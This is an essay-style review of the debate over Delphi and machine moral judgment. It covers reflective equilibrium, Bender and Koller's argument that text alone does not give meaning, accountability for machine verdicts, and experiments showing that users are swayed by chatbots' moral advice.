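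Someone might think it fine to refuse a flat to a Roma family, yet accept that a landlord shouldn't turn people away for something that has no bearing on how they would treat the flat. If she looks for a relevant difference and finds none, she has to give up one of these views, and in this case she gives up her judgment about the family. In other cases, a person might give up the principle instead. Someone who believes in never lying might do so on imagining a murderer asking where a friend is hiding. A poll would have recorded only the first person's initial opinion about the flat.

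The builders can also use reflective equilibrium to answer the complaint that a system trained on conflicting judgments must contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this complaint "philosophically mistaken". A finished set of moral principles has to be consistent, but it can be developed from judgments that conflict, and much of moral philosophy is about how to do that.

They are right about the method, but Delphi didn't use it. The builders' own examples show unresolved conflicts in its verdicts. It rated practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 okay and at 12:30 rude. It called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but accepted torturing one "if others don't see it". Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't complete both ends of reflective equilibrium, and offer it as a foundation for systems that might. (They later built an experimental hybrid that combines it with written moral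 rules.)

Adding principles also weakens one of the original reasons for learning from examples, which was to keep scientists from imposing their own values. Somebody has to choose the principles, and people who use reflective equilibrium may not all end up with the same ones.

These ideas were not new in 2021. In their Carnegie Council essay, Allen and Karlan complained that the builders had borrowed the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" from two decades of scholarship on machine morality without mentioning it. They saw no sign that the builders knew its arguments that neither approach is enough alone, and accused them of "disciplinary hubris" for dismissing the application of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". Allen had a stake in this, having co-written *Moral Machines* (2009), a book about teaching robots right from wrong, with Wendell Wallach.

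The complaint seems to have been fair about the first version of the paper. The 2022 revision cites Wallach and Allen's book, in part for the idea of a hybrid, and mentions earlier attempts to program moral reasoning in formal logic. One of its authors, Regina Rini, is a philosopher. The revision improved the scholarship more than the model, which still learned from examples in the same way.

### Luck in the training data

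Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, explains what is wrong with a purely bottom-up system even when its verdicts are good. Such a system has true moral beliefs only if its data happened to be morally correct, and it would have learned the opposite just as readily from bad data. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, meaning that someone arrives at a true belief by good fortune. (It differs from moral luck, which concerns praise and blame for things outside a person's control.)

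Olson proposes a way to measure this luck, adapted from questionnaires that psychologists used to study whether children distinguish morality from convention. A researcher first trains a system on ordinary judgments, then retrains it on reversed ones, such as that people should hit others with a bat. The system's judgments should change on conventions, such as which bathroom a boy may enter, but not on killing. The system must also trace its moral judgments back to first principles, and it may answer "uncertain". Olson reports no results, but a system that only copies its labels would presumably reverse its judgments on killing as easily as those on bathrooms.

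The test depends on a distinction between morality and convention that Delphi's builders don't think anyone can draw coherently. Also, a system with a cruel principle built in would resist reversed data as firmly as one with a good principle, and only the part of the test in which people inspect the system's justifications could expose the problem. Olson takes seriously the related objection that building first principles into a system merely gives the programmers' opinions a higher status than everyone else's. Olson answers that the principles should be very abstract, such as the worth of a human being.

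That answer is reasonable, but it is in tension with Talat and colleagues' demand that people be able to contest any moral view. Principles firm enough to withstand a campaign by bigots could also withstand reformers who had found a real mistake in them. Very abstract principles, such as human worth, reduce that risk because reformers rarely need to dispute them, and the abolitionists appealed to human worth themselves. But the more abstract a principle is, the less it helps decide a particular case, and the system would again have to learn from people's judgments what counts as harming someone.

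## The linguists' argument that text alone does not give meaning

A system can learn what counts as harming someone from people's written judgments only if it can learn what harm is from text. Some linguists deny that this is possible. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They published the paper more than a year before Delphi appeared, in response to researchers and journalists who wrote that general language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understood" language.

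### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language. That something is usually a communicative intent, which is what the speaker is trying to do by speaking, such as informing someone, asking for something or just being sociable. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, meaning is a relation

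*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

a collection of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*.

People do this with the help of conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever anyone uses it. Suppose a woman tells the man upstairs, who is practising the drums, that it's half past midnight. The conventional meaning of her sentence is a time of day, but her intent is to make him stop. He can work this out because he knows about the drums, the thin ceiling and her job at the bakery, none of which would appear in a transcript of her remark.

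Bender and Koller's argument has three steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two kinds of thing by examining only one of them.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The training data don't show what any program does when it runs, yet the model is asked to run one. In another example, a model has English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and has to count the dogs jumping in a picture. They agree that these tests are ridiculously unfair, but their point is that the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

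The linguists also cite research on how children learn to talk. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from hearing a person in the room but not from hearing a recording. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about machines, which can process more words than any child could hear in a lifetime.

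### The octopus

The paper is best known for a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts, though he has never seen the things they refer to. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

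O can manage small talk easily because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so he repeats something B often said in reply to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and O can't help. Bender and Koller write that A would have discovered the deception at this point if the bear hadn't eaten her first.

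They typed a similar plea into GPT-2 and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Julian Michael's essay on the controversy, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding bear advice from its successor, GPT-3, by wording the prompt carefully. Michael didn't think this refuted the argument, since GPT-3's training text very probably included advice about bears. Bender herself said in an online discussion that the story was meant to show what O's input lacks, and that whether O could fool A wasn't really the point.

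### Fluent text and its readers

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues made generous readings like A's of "Cool idea, great job!" a central concern. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that readers supply the coherence they find in its output. When people read a sentence in a language they know, they automatically imagine someone who meant something by it, and they can't easily stop when the author is a program.

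Mistaking fluent machine output for what a person meant can hurt people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and readers took it for what he had meant. A visitor to Ask Delphi who read its answers the same way would take "it's wrong" as somebody's considered opinion.

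Bender, Gebru and colleagues also describe a risk they call value-lock. Social movements change the words people use and the norms behind them, but companies can't afford to retrain large models every time. Technology built on such a model can therefore keep older, less inclusive attitudes in circulation. This is close to the complaint that Delphi would have classified the early abolitionists' view as wrong. The risk doesn't depend on the theory of meaning, because a model that understood every word written in 1850 would have the same fault.

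### From coconuts to moral verdicts

Talat and colleagues apply these arguments to Delphi. They argue that ethics needs debate, and add that debate requires agency. They cite the parrots paper for the claim that language models mimic without understanding, and Bender and Koller for the claim that the models have no communicative intent, and conclude that the models "lack what is required". They also object to how Delphi's builders described it, for example as having "strong moral reasoning capabilities", and remark that nobody would say a car "demonstrates strong acceleration capabilities".

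Jacob Eisenstein made a more modest demand when he remarked that linguistic ambiguity has to come before ethical ambiguity. A test could show whether a system handles ambiguous sentences. One that passed would presumably satisfy him, though Bender and Koller could still maintain that it had learned only patterns of form.

People often run together several conclusions about verdict systems that need different premises.

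| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't understand the situation | Meaning connects words to something outside language, the training data contain only words, and words alone don't reveal the connection |
| The system doesn't assert its verdict | Asserting something takes an intention to tell someone that it is so, or a commitment to its being so, and the system has neither |
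| The system can't take part in moral debate | A participant has to offer reasons, respond to other people's reasons and stand by a position, and the system fails at one of these or more |

Someone can understand a sentence without asserting it, as an actor does when he says "it's wrong" on stage. So even if a model learned the full meaning of its verdicts, it might not be asserting them. The octopus, by contrast, has intentions, since he is lonely and wants A to think he is B, but he doesn't know what his messages mean. An argument about what a system can learn from text therefore can't establish that the system has no intentions. That would take a separate argument about what kind of thing a language model is.

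It takes hardly any theory to show that Delphi couldn't debate, since it gave short verdicts without reasons. Current chatbots do give reasons. To argue that they can't debate either, a critic would have to claim that they don't understand those reasons or that nobody can hold them to a position, which is a claim about responsibility rather than language.

### Whether a judgment is more than text

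Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings of text. They said it doesn't cover a model trained further on data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning, because a sufficiently sophisticated model might learn some aspects of meaning from such data. Delphi learned from situations paired with judgments. Talat and colleagues note that this method rests on the assumption that such pairs are enough for the task, but they don't discuss whether Bender and Koller's argument still applies to Delphi, given those pairs.

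The answer depends on where the pairs came from. Each pair from Social Chemistry, the largest source, is a crowdworker's sentence split in two, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". A model that read the whole sentence on a website would have had almost the same information, except that the pairing also marks which half counts as the verdict. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, the internet abbreviation "tl;dr", which researchers used to prompt models for a summary. They leave open whether the model has learned to find summaries without understanding the text, or whether declaring what the abbreviation stands for has given the model something more than form.

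ETHICS and Social Bias Frames more plausibly contain something beyond text, because their annotators assigned categories to existing descriptions. Each category records a reaction. If calling something wrong is at least partly a way of expressing disapproval, a record of who disapproved of what is evidence about the meaning of "wrong". It isn't evidence about the meaning of "bear" or "electric socket", because the annotators, like the model, were reading sentences. Delphi's training probably gave it some grounding for its verdicts but very little for the situations it judged.

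### How much a text can reveal

Several replies to Bender and Koller dispute the third step of their argument, that forms alone can't reveal how they relate to anything else. Michael imagines that the octopus has learned where every colour word falls on scales such as "light" to "dark" and "warm" to "cool", without knowing what any of these words refer to. The octopus then swims ashore, where A shows it something light, something dark, something warm and something cool. It can now pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael thinks the octopus must have learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

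If so, text can teach a great deal of meaning to a learner who gets a small "toehold" from elsewhere, and the dispute is then about how large the toehold must be. Bender granted in the online discussion that a toehold combined with the patterns in language could take a learner "a long ways". For ethics, the toehold might have to include some experience of pain or of wanting something, which is harder to provide than the experience of walking along a beach.

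Some text may even contain information about its own meaning. For example, programmers include tests in their code that state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could use these tests to discover what Java programs do, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Michael replied that a model needs no special equipment, because the best way to predict what comes next in a line that tests a function is usually to work out what the function returns.

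*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalized this disagreement. It models a learner that can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always receives a correct answer. From these answers, the learner must build representations of the expressions that show which ones have the same value in each context.

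The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value everywhere, as in arithmetic. It checks possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position. "2+6" and "4+4" get the same representation, so the learner can identify them as equal without any knowledge of what eight is.

Learning meaning from text alone can fail if an expression's value changes with the context. Merrill and colleagues constructed programs that check whether a number *n* is smaller than a hidden constant *m*, which may be any whole number or infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about values of *n* up to 1,000, and "*n* < *m*" was true each time. Then *m* could be infinite, making the statement always true, or it could be 1,001, making the statement false from 1,001 onwards. However many values the learner checks, a larger finite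 *m* remains possible, so no finite number of questions can establish that *m* is infinite.

The proof is sound, but it depends on strict assumptions. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find where the answers change in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues' definition of success also allows no mistakes, and a human who had only the same answers to go on would fail too. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. The difference between the two cases is the useful part for moral language, because "wrong" behaves much more like an expression whose value depends on context than like "2+6".

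Michael points out another weakness in the behavioural version of Bender and Koller's claim. Under this version, some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained only on form, so a sceptic can respond to any success by asking for a harder test. He recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a test of common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered that "the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Later studies showed that she was right about that test, but a person who always gives this answer can't learn from evidence.

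### Other accounts of meaning

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first step of the argument. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they defend the view that a concept gets its meaning from its role in relation to other concepts. On this view, someone knows what a promise is if they connect it in the right ways with trust, obligation, breaking one's word and being let off. Language models could have some of this structure. Piantadosi and Hill add that to find out whether a model has it, one has to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other, rather than its training data or objective.

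Their account seems to fit moral words better than words like "coconut". Nobody can point at an obligation, and most people learn the finer distinctions between rudeness, cruelty and injustice largely through talk. But a person can have all the relations right and still not see that the thing in front of them is cruel, and it is hard to explain what that person is missing with a theory of roles.

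Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen challenge the second step, that models receive only form, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that a word's reference depends on its history and not on what the speaker knows. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he got it from a community that used it for them. A language model's training text comes from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer as well.

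That would mean Delphi's "bear" refers to bears, but a word can refer to something its user knows little about. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he was not good at identifying trees. Even if Delphi's word refers to bears, it remains open whether Delphi asserts anything and whether its verdict about the bear is sensible.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go furthest in disputing this argument. They define meaning as a relation in which one experience picks out another, and extend "experience" to cover the tokens that a language model processes. They call values such as fairness "social objects", made up of everything that people in a society have said and done with them. Societies record most of this in text, so they conclude that a model trained on enough text has already grasped morality "in concept". They add that having no body may even help, since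 a body would tie the model to one point of view.

Pock and colleagues apply this to an imaginary system like Delphi that rates "helping a friend spread fake news" as acceptable. They suggest that this verdict, which people would usually call a mistake and correct, may reveal a moral outlook that really exists in the society that produced the text. Perhaps it does, because some people do value loyalty to friends above accuracy. But the verdict could equally be a statistical accident, like Delphi's trouble with mashed potatoes, and their theory offers no obvious way to tell which it is.

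Their defence also supports Delphi less than its title suggests. They admire models that preserve a society's contradictions, and they warn that training a model towards particular values, as Delphi was trained, reduces those contradictions. They concede that cultures with strong oral traditions are barely represented in the data. They also say that models mean things without having intentions, so even if they are right, Delphi would understand moral concepts without asserting its verdicts.

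### Where the two sides stand

In the philosophy section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues found it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why the models couldn't.

Bender still held this view in April 2025, when she repeated the octopus argument in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, and added that "the meaning is not in the text". Knowing a language gives a reader only the conventional meaning. The reader then needs common sense and the surrounding conversation to work out what the speaker has publicly committed to, and further reasoning to see what follows. If a man wonders aloud whether to take his umbrella and asks whether it's raining, a friend who answers "yes" has committed herself to the claim that it's raining, but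 she can still deny having told him to take the umbrella. On Bender's view, people make meaning together in this way, and nobody designed language models to do it.

She has some support from newer theory. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) accepts answers within a margin of error, where Merrill and colleagues required perfection. It uses information theory to set limits on how accurately a representation of the text can reveal what a speaker meant in context. It concludes that text-only models shouldn't serve as a theory of how people infer meaning in natural communication, because context is missing. A human reader with only the transcript would presumably face the same limit, as with the remark about half past midnight. The result is therefore a more exact form of the complaint about context-stripping, and it applies to the crowdworkers who judged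 one-line situations as well as to Delphi.

Research on the inner workings of models has mostly provided evidence against this argument. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal states, and when they altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" using an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

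These findings are hard to reconcile with the description of a language model as haphazardly stitching words together. They are the sort of evidence Piantadosi and Hill asked for. They don't refute Bender and Koller, who could reply that a representation of Texas with all the right connections to Dallas and Austin still isn't connected to the actual place. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether "meaning" should require a connection to the thing represented.

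The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to, because developers now commonly train leading models on images and people's ratings of the models' answers as well as on text. Bender and Koller always accepted that a system could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data reflect what people intend. Their argument applies better to the text-only models of its own time, including the one Delphi's builders started from.

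### Predicting what people would say

Bender and Koller accept that the octopus predicts B's replies with great accuracy before he cuts the cable. A system used only to predict human judgments has the same task. The crowdworkers read a sentence and responded with a phrase or a category, so the system never has to deal with a bear, only with what people write about bears. Bender and Koller would likewise conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if a model trained only on text translated as well as the best systems.

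So the argument doesn't show that the predictions are bad for this purpose. It matters even less that the system asserts nothing and can't join a debate, since an opinion poll doesn't need to do either. The argument does give a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar situations, because people keep saying new things and no stock of remembered replies will cover them all. Delphi's verdict on violently mashing potatoes looks like a failure of this kind. But researchers can measure such failures without a theory of meaning, by comparing predictions with people's answers on new kinds of cases.

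Michael makes a related point that also applies to predictors. A model trained on encyclopedias, newspapers and schoolbooks learns facts, common beliefs and whatever the news reports, which mostly but not always agree. The text doesn't label which is which, so whoever uses the model has to define what it should predict. For moral judgments, the options include what people think, what they say in public and what they teach their children.

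## Moral authority, accountability and how people respond to machine advice

A pollster who misreports public opinion makes an ordinary mistake that somebody can point out. Advice raises a further problem, because if one of the many visitors who asked Delphi what they ought to do acted on a bad answer, it isn't obvious who gave it. Talat and colleagues think that nobody did, in the sense that matters for ethics, which is one of their reasons for opposing such systems. How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether people act on a machine's moral advice, which psychologists have since begun to test.

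### Who answers for a verdict

People hold agents, but not machines, responsible for what they do. Talat and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were agents, so in principle somebody could have asked one of them to defend the rule about blenders at five in the morning. Delphi's training then recombined their judgments into verdicts on cases they hadn't considered, and they didn't know about those verdicts or have any control over them. Delphi's builders said they were only modelling what other people think. Talat and colleagues conclude that the verdicts rest on a supposed common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for", and they find it convenient that this voice of the people belongs to no particular person or company.

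Critics expect the accountability problem to get worse when developers build a system that issues moral verdicts into another program. Suppose a lender's software reads letters from borrowers who have missed payments and uses such a system to judge whether each borrower has behaved badly. A rejected borrower can dispute the figure for her income, and European data protection law may give her a right to challenge the automated decision. But she can't dispute a moral verdict she has never seen, and even if she saw it, it would come with no stated principle for her to argue against.

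The lender is still responsible for the refusal, though, and the Allen Institute was responsible for Delphi. It released the system under its own name, and its researchers signed the paper and dealt with the complaints. Yet nobody could defend a particular verdict. The builders could explain how they had trained Delphi, but not why it classed drumming as fine at 12:15 and rude at 12:30.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, treat gaps in responsibility as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. A dog's owner can be liable for what the dog does, even though she doesn't fully control it. They also cite a proposal to make users of self-driving cars pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they impose on others. They admit that such schemes won't satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished. The schemes also suit car crashes better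 than moral advice, because an insurer would struggle to price harms such as a family quarrel that began with a chatbot's answer.

People may also blame the machine instead of the company that made it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment in which researchers led some of about 100 participants to see more of a mind in an AI system. These participants blamed the AI more and the company less, each by about a third of a standard deviation. The evidence is weak, because both differences only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar with chatbots: displays of confidence and personal-sounding opinions encourage people to attribute moral qualities to a program. Chatbot answers contain many more of these cues than Delphi's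 short phrases did.

### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

Talat and colleagues adapted their phrase "unsafe at any accuracy" from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the dangers manufacturers had designed into American cars. A more accurate system for giving moral verdicts would still produce prescriptions that nobody holds as their own view or can contest.

Talat and colleagues propose instead to treat a language model like a seat belt, which prevents injuries without understanding ethics. Developers can find and reduce a model's biases, for example, and leave moral decisions to the people who use it. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) call a machine implicitly ethical if its designers built it to avoid unethical consequences, and explicitly ethical if they built it to behave ethically. A seat belt is at most implicitly ethical, and Talat and colleagues want language models to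 stay that way too.

The analogy works well for a translation program or a spam filter, but less well for a system that people talk to about their lives. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister that her brother-in-law is having an affair, the chatbot can recommend something, list considerations on both sides or decline to answer. Any of these responses could affect what she does, and the chatbot's developers have to decide which one to train it to give. Treating the model as a safety device doesn't remove that decision, but it does leave it to people who can be asked about it, which is much of what Talat and colleagues wanted.

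### Whether a machine can have moral authority

Some philosophers think better engineering or clearer lines of responsibility would make no difference. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has long argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

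Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow. They wouldn't think the same of a man who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or who lets a trusted mechanic decide how to fix his car. Sparrow explains the difference with ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone can do a sum for you because it is the same problem for everyone, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, and if Adam later regrets the decision, he will regret it as his own.

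Sparrow also thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has had to make the same decision about a parent can say something that would be glib from someone else. Machines can't "stand behind their words" because they have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or bodies that could express it. On this view, a machine can give moral advice only as a book can. Sparrow thinks training it on more ethics wouldn't help, because there is no body of ethical truths to train it on.

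The story about Adam conflates taking advice from a machine with giving up thinking. He would be just as shallow if he had phoned a wise uncle, done as he was told and slept soundly. Sparrow agrees that Adam stays responsible whoever advises him, so his responsibility is not an objection to machine advice in particular.

The claim about authority is harder to answer, but it applies to some kinds of advice more than others. Suppose the app had pointed out that Zack often put his family first, whatever he argued in print, and that this might affect what he would want now. Adam could check that against his own memories, and it wouldn't matter who had noticed it. Sparrow allows that anyone can offer new ways of framing a dilemma, though he thinks such advice often leaves people unmoved. If the app's only answer is "it's wrong," Adam has nothing to check and can only ask whether to trust the source.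 Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger against Delphi than against a system that gives reasons.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), which critics of moral machines often cite, van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether anyone has a good reason to build a machine that reasons morally. They leave open whether such a machine is possible. A common reason given is that robots will inevitably work in hospitals and homes, where their actions have moral consequences. They reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home doesn't need to reason about ethics, and neither does Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the human operator, who decides what to do.

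Another common reason given for building moral machines is that they would be better moral reasoners than people, since they don't get tired or take sides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that nobody could establish this without a standard of moral truth to judge the machines by. Even if the machines were better, people who handed their moral decisions over might lose the ability to make them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports a similar doubt from Sven Nyholm, who thinks people can more easily use AI to act as if they had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would call the useful ones "safe robots" instead.

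Formosa and Ryan reply that safety isn't always enough. A robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to put one patient's safety before another's. A care robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take a drug he has decided to refuse. They agree that safety is enough for a toaster and think the debate should be about particular machines and uses, which seems sensible. They treat the loss of moral skill in the same way, as a reason to be careful about how much people hand over to machines.

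Neither side quite anticipated that users would give general chatbots a moral role. They do this whenever they ask a chatbot what they should do, even if the company selling it never claims that it can reason about ethics or gives it such a role.

### Advice that contradicted itself

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

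They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States and gave each of them one of two well-known dilemmas. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers. Half the conditions attributed it to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, and half to an unnamed "moral advisor".

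In both dilemmas, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice after reading an answer in favour of it than after reading one against it, whether or not they knew that the answer came from ChatGPT. In the bridge dilemma, the answer attributed to a moral adviser changed which view the majority took. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice, while only 67 percent thought this was true of the other participants. The judgments that people said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read.

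The design limits what these results can prove. Write *D* for the size of the effect:

*D* = P(approves | advice in favour) − P(approves | advice against).

If 60 percent approve after one kind of advice and 40 percent after the other, *D* is 20 points. But every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show whether favourable advice raised approval, unfavourable advice lowered it, or both. The researchers also analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense if the question is how advice affects people who take it in. But those who couldn't remember the advice were probably less affected by it, so *D* would presumably be smaller across all participants.

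Krügel and colleagues also say that the effect was almost the same whoever the adviser was. That is fair for the switch dilemma, but in the bridge dilemma the human-sounding adviser seems to have had more influence, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Telling people that the answer came from a chatbot may therefore have reduced its influence a little, but clearly didn't eliminate it.

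*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, and it affected some non-moral decisions too. But it didn't sway every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more easily influenced, while trust in AI made no difference. Asking people whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

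These findings concern what people say about invented cases in which they have nothing to lose. A person who changes her answer about a trolley problem after reading a paragraph of advice might not change her mind about reporting a colleague. But she might be swayed there too if she has no firm view and the chatbot is the only adviser she consults.

### Advice that people rated highly

Other researchers have asked people to judge a machine's moral writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage, and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants said which passage was better in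 each of ten respects without knowing who had written them, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages.

Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on most measures. On average, they judged GPT-4's passage more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than they did the student's. The margin was about two pairs for agreement, one and a half for trustworthiness, and just over one for virtue. Compassion ratings did not differ. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified it more than half the time.

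Half of the acts were moral wrongs, like the robbery, and half only broke a convention, like the T-shirt at the funeral. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages more strongly for the moral wrongs. Hardly anyone would defend those acts, so participants were probably comparing explanations of a verdict they already accepted, and GPT-4 writes such explanations fluently. On the armed robbery, it wrote about the victim's right to safety, while the student called the victim "hard-working", which nothing in the scenario supported. The researchers had picked the best answers from 68 students, but these were still only a few sentences long and written by beginners. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style.

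In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, with a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times's column "The Ethicist". Two of the four researchers worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which had built Delphi. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

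This is an impressive result, but The Decoder's headline goes beyond it, because the study used only one expert and recruited its raters from the public online. People need ethicists partly because they can't reliably tell which of two answers to a hard moral question is correct. An early version of the paper claimed that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", while the published title mentions only *perceived* expertise, which is what the experiment measured. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted by Scientific American, advised readers to treat such findings with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

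High ratings also don't mean that people would follow the advice, or even ask for it. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to consult an AI system on a moral question, and the average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In 2025, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted a human moral adviser more than an artificial one that gave identical advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that the advice's quality and knowledge of its source both affect trust.

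People can evidently admire a machine's advice when they don't know its source, distrust it when they do, and still be influenced by it. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Ikeda are more relevant to deference because they measured what participants decided. They used early versions of ChatGPT, whose advice Krügel and colleagues called well phrased but "not particularly deep". The better ratings for later models are no reason to expect them to influence people less.

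### Chatbots and the companies that answer for them

Few people now build dedicated verdict systems like Delphi, but general chatbots give moral advice to far more people than Delphi ever reached. ChatGPT already had more than 150 million users when Aharoni and colleagues wrote their paper. If one in a hundred of them had asked one moral question a month, ChatGPT would have received 1.5 million moral questions a month. Delphi took about nine months to receive four million queries of every kind.

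A change to one model can change the advice that many people get. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper raises the possibility that developers' own ethical judgments played a part, though the shift could also have been a side effect of other changes.

Developers have since begun to publish the values they intend their models to have. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec, which covers, among other things, whose instructions its models should follow when instructions conflict and how they should handle contested questions.

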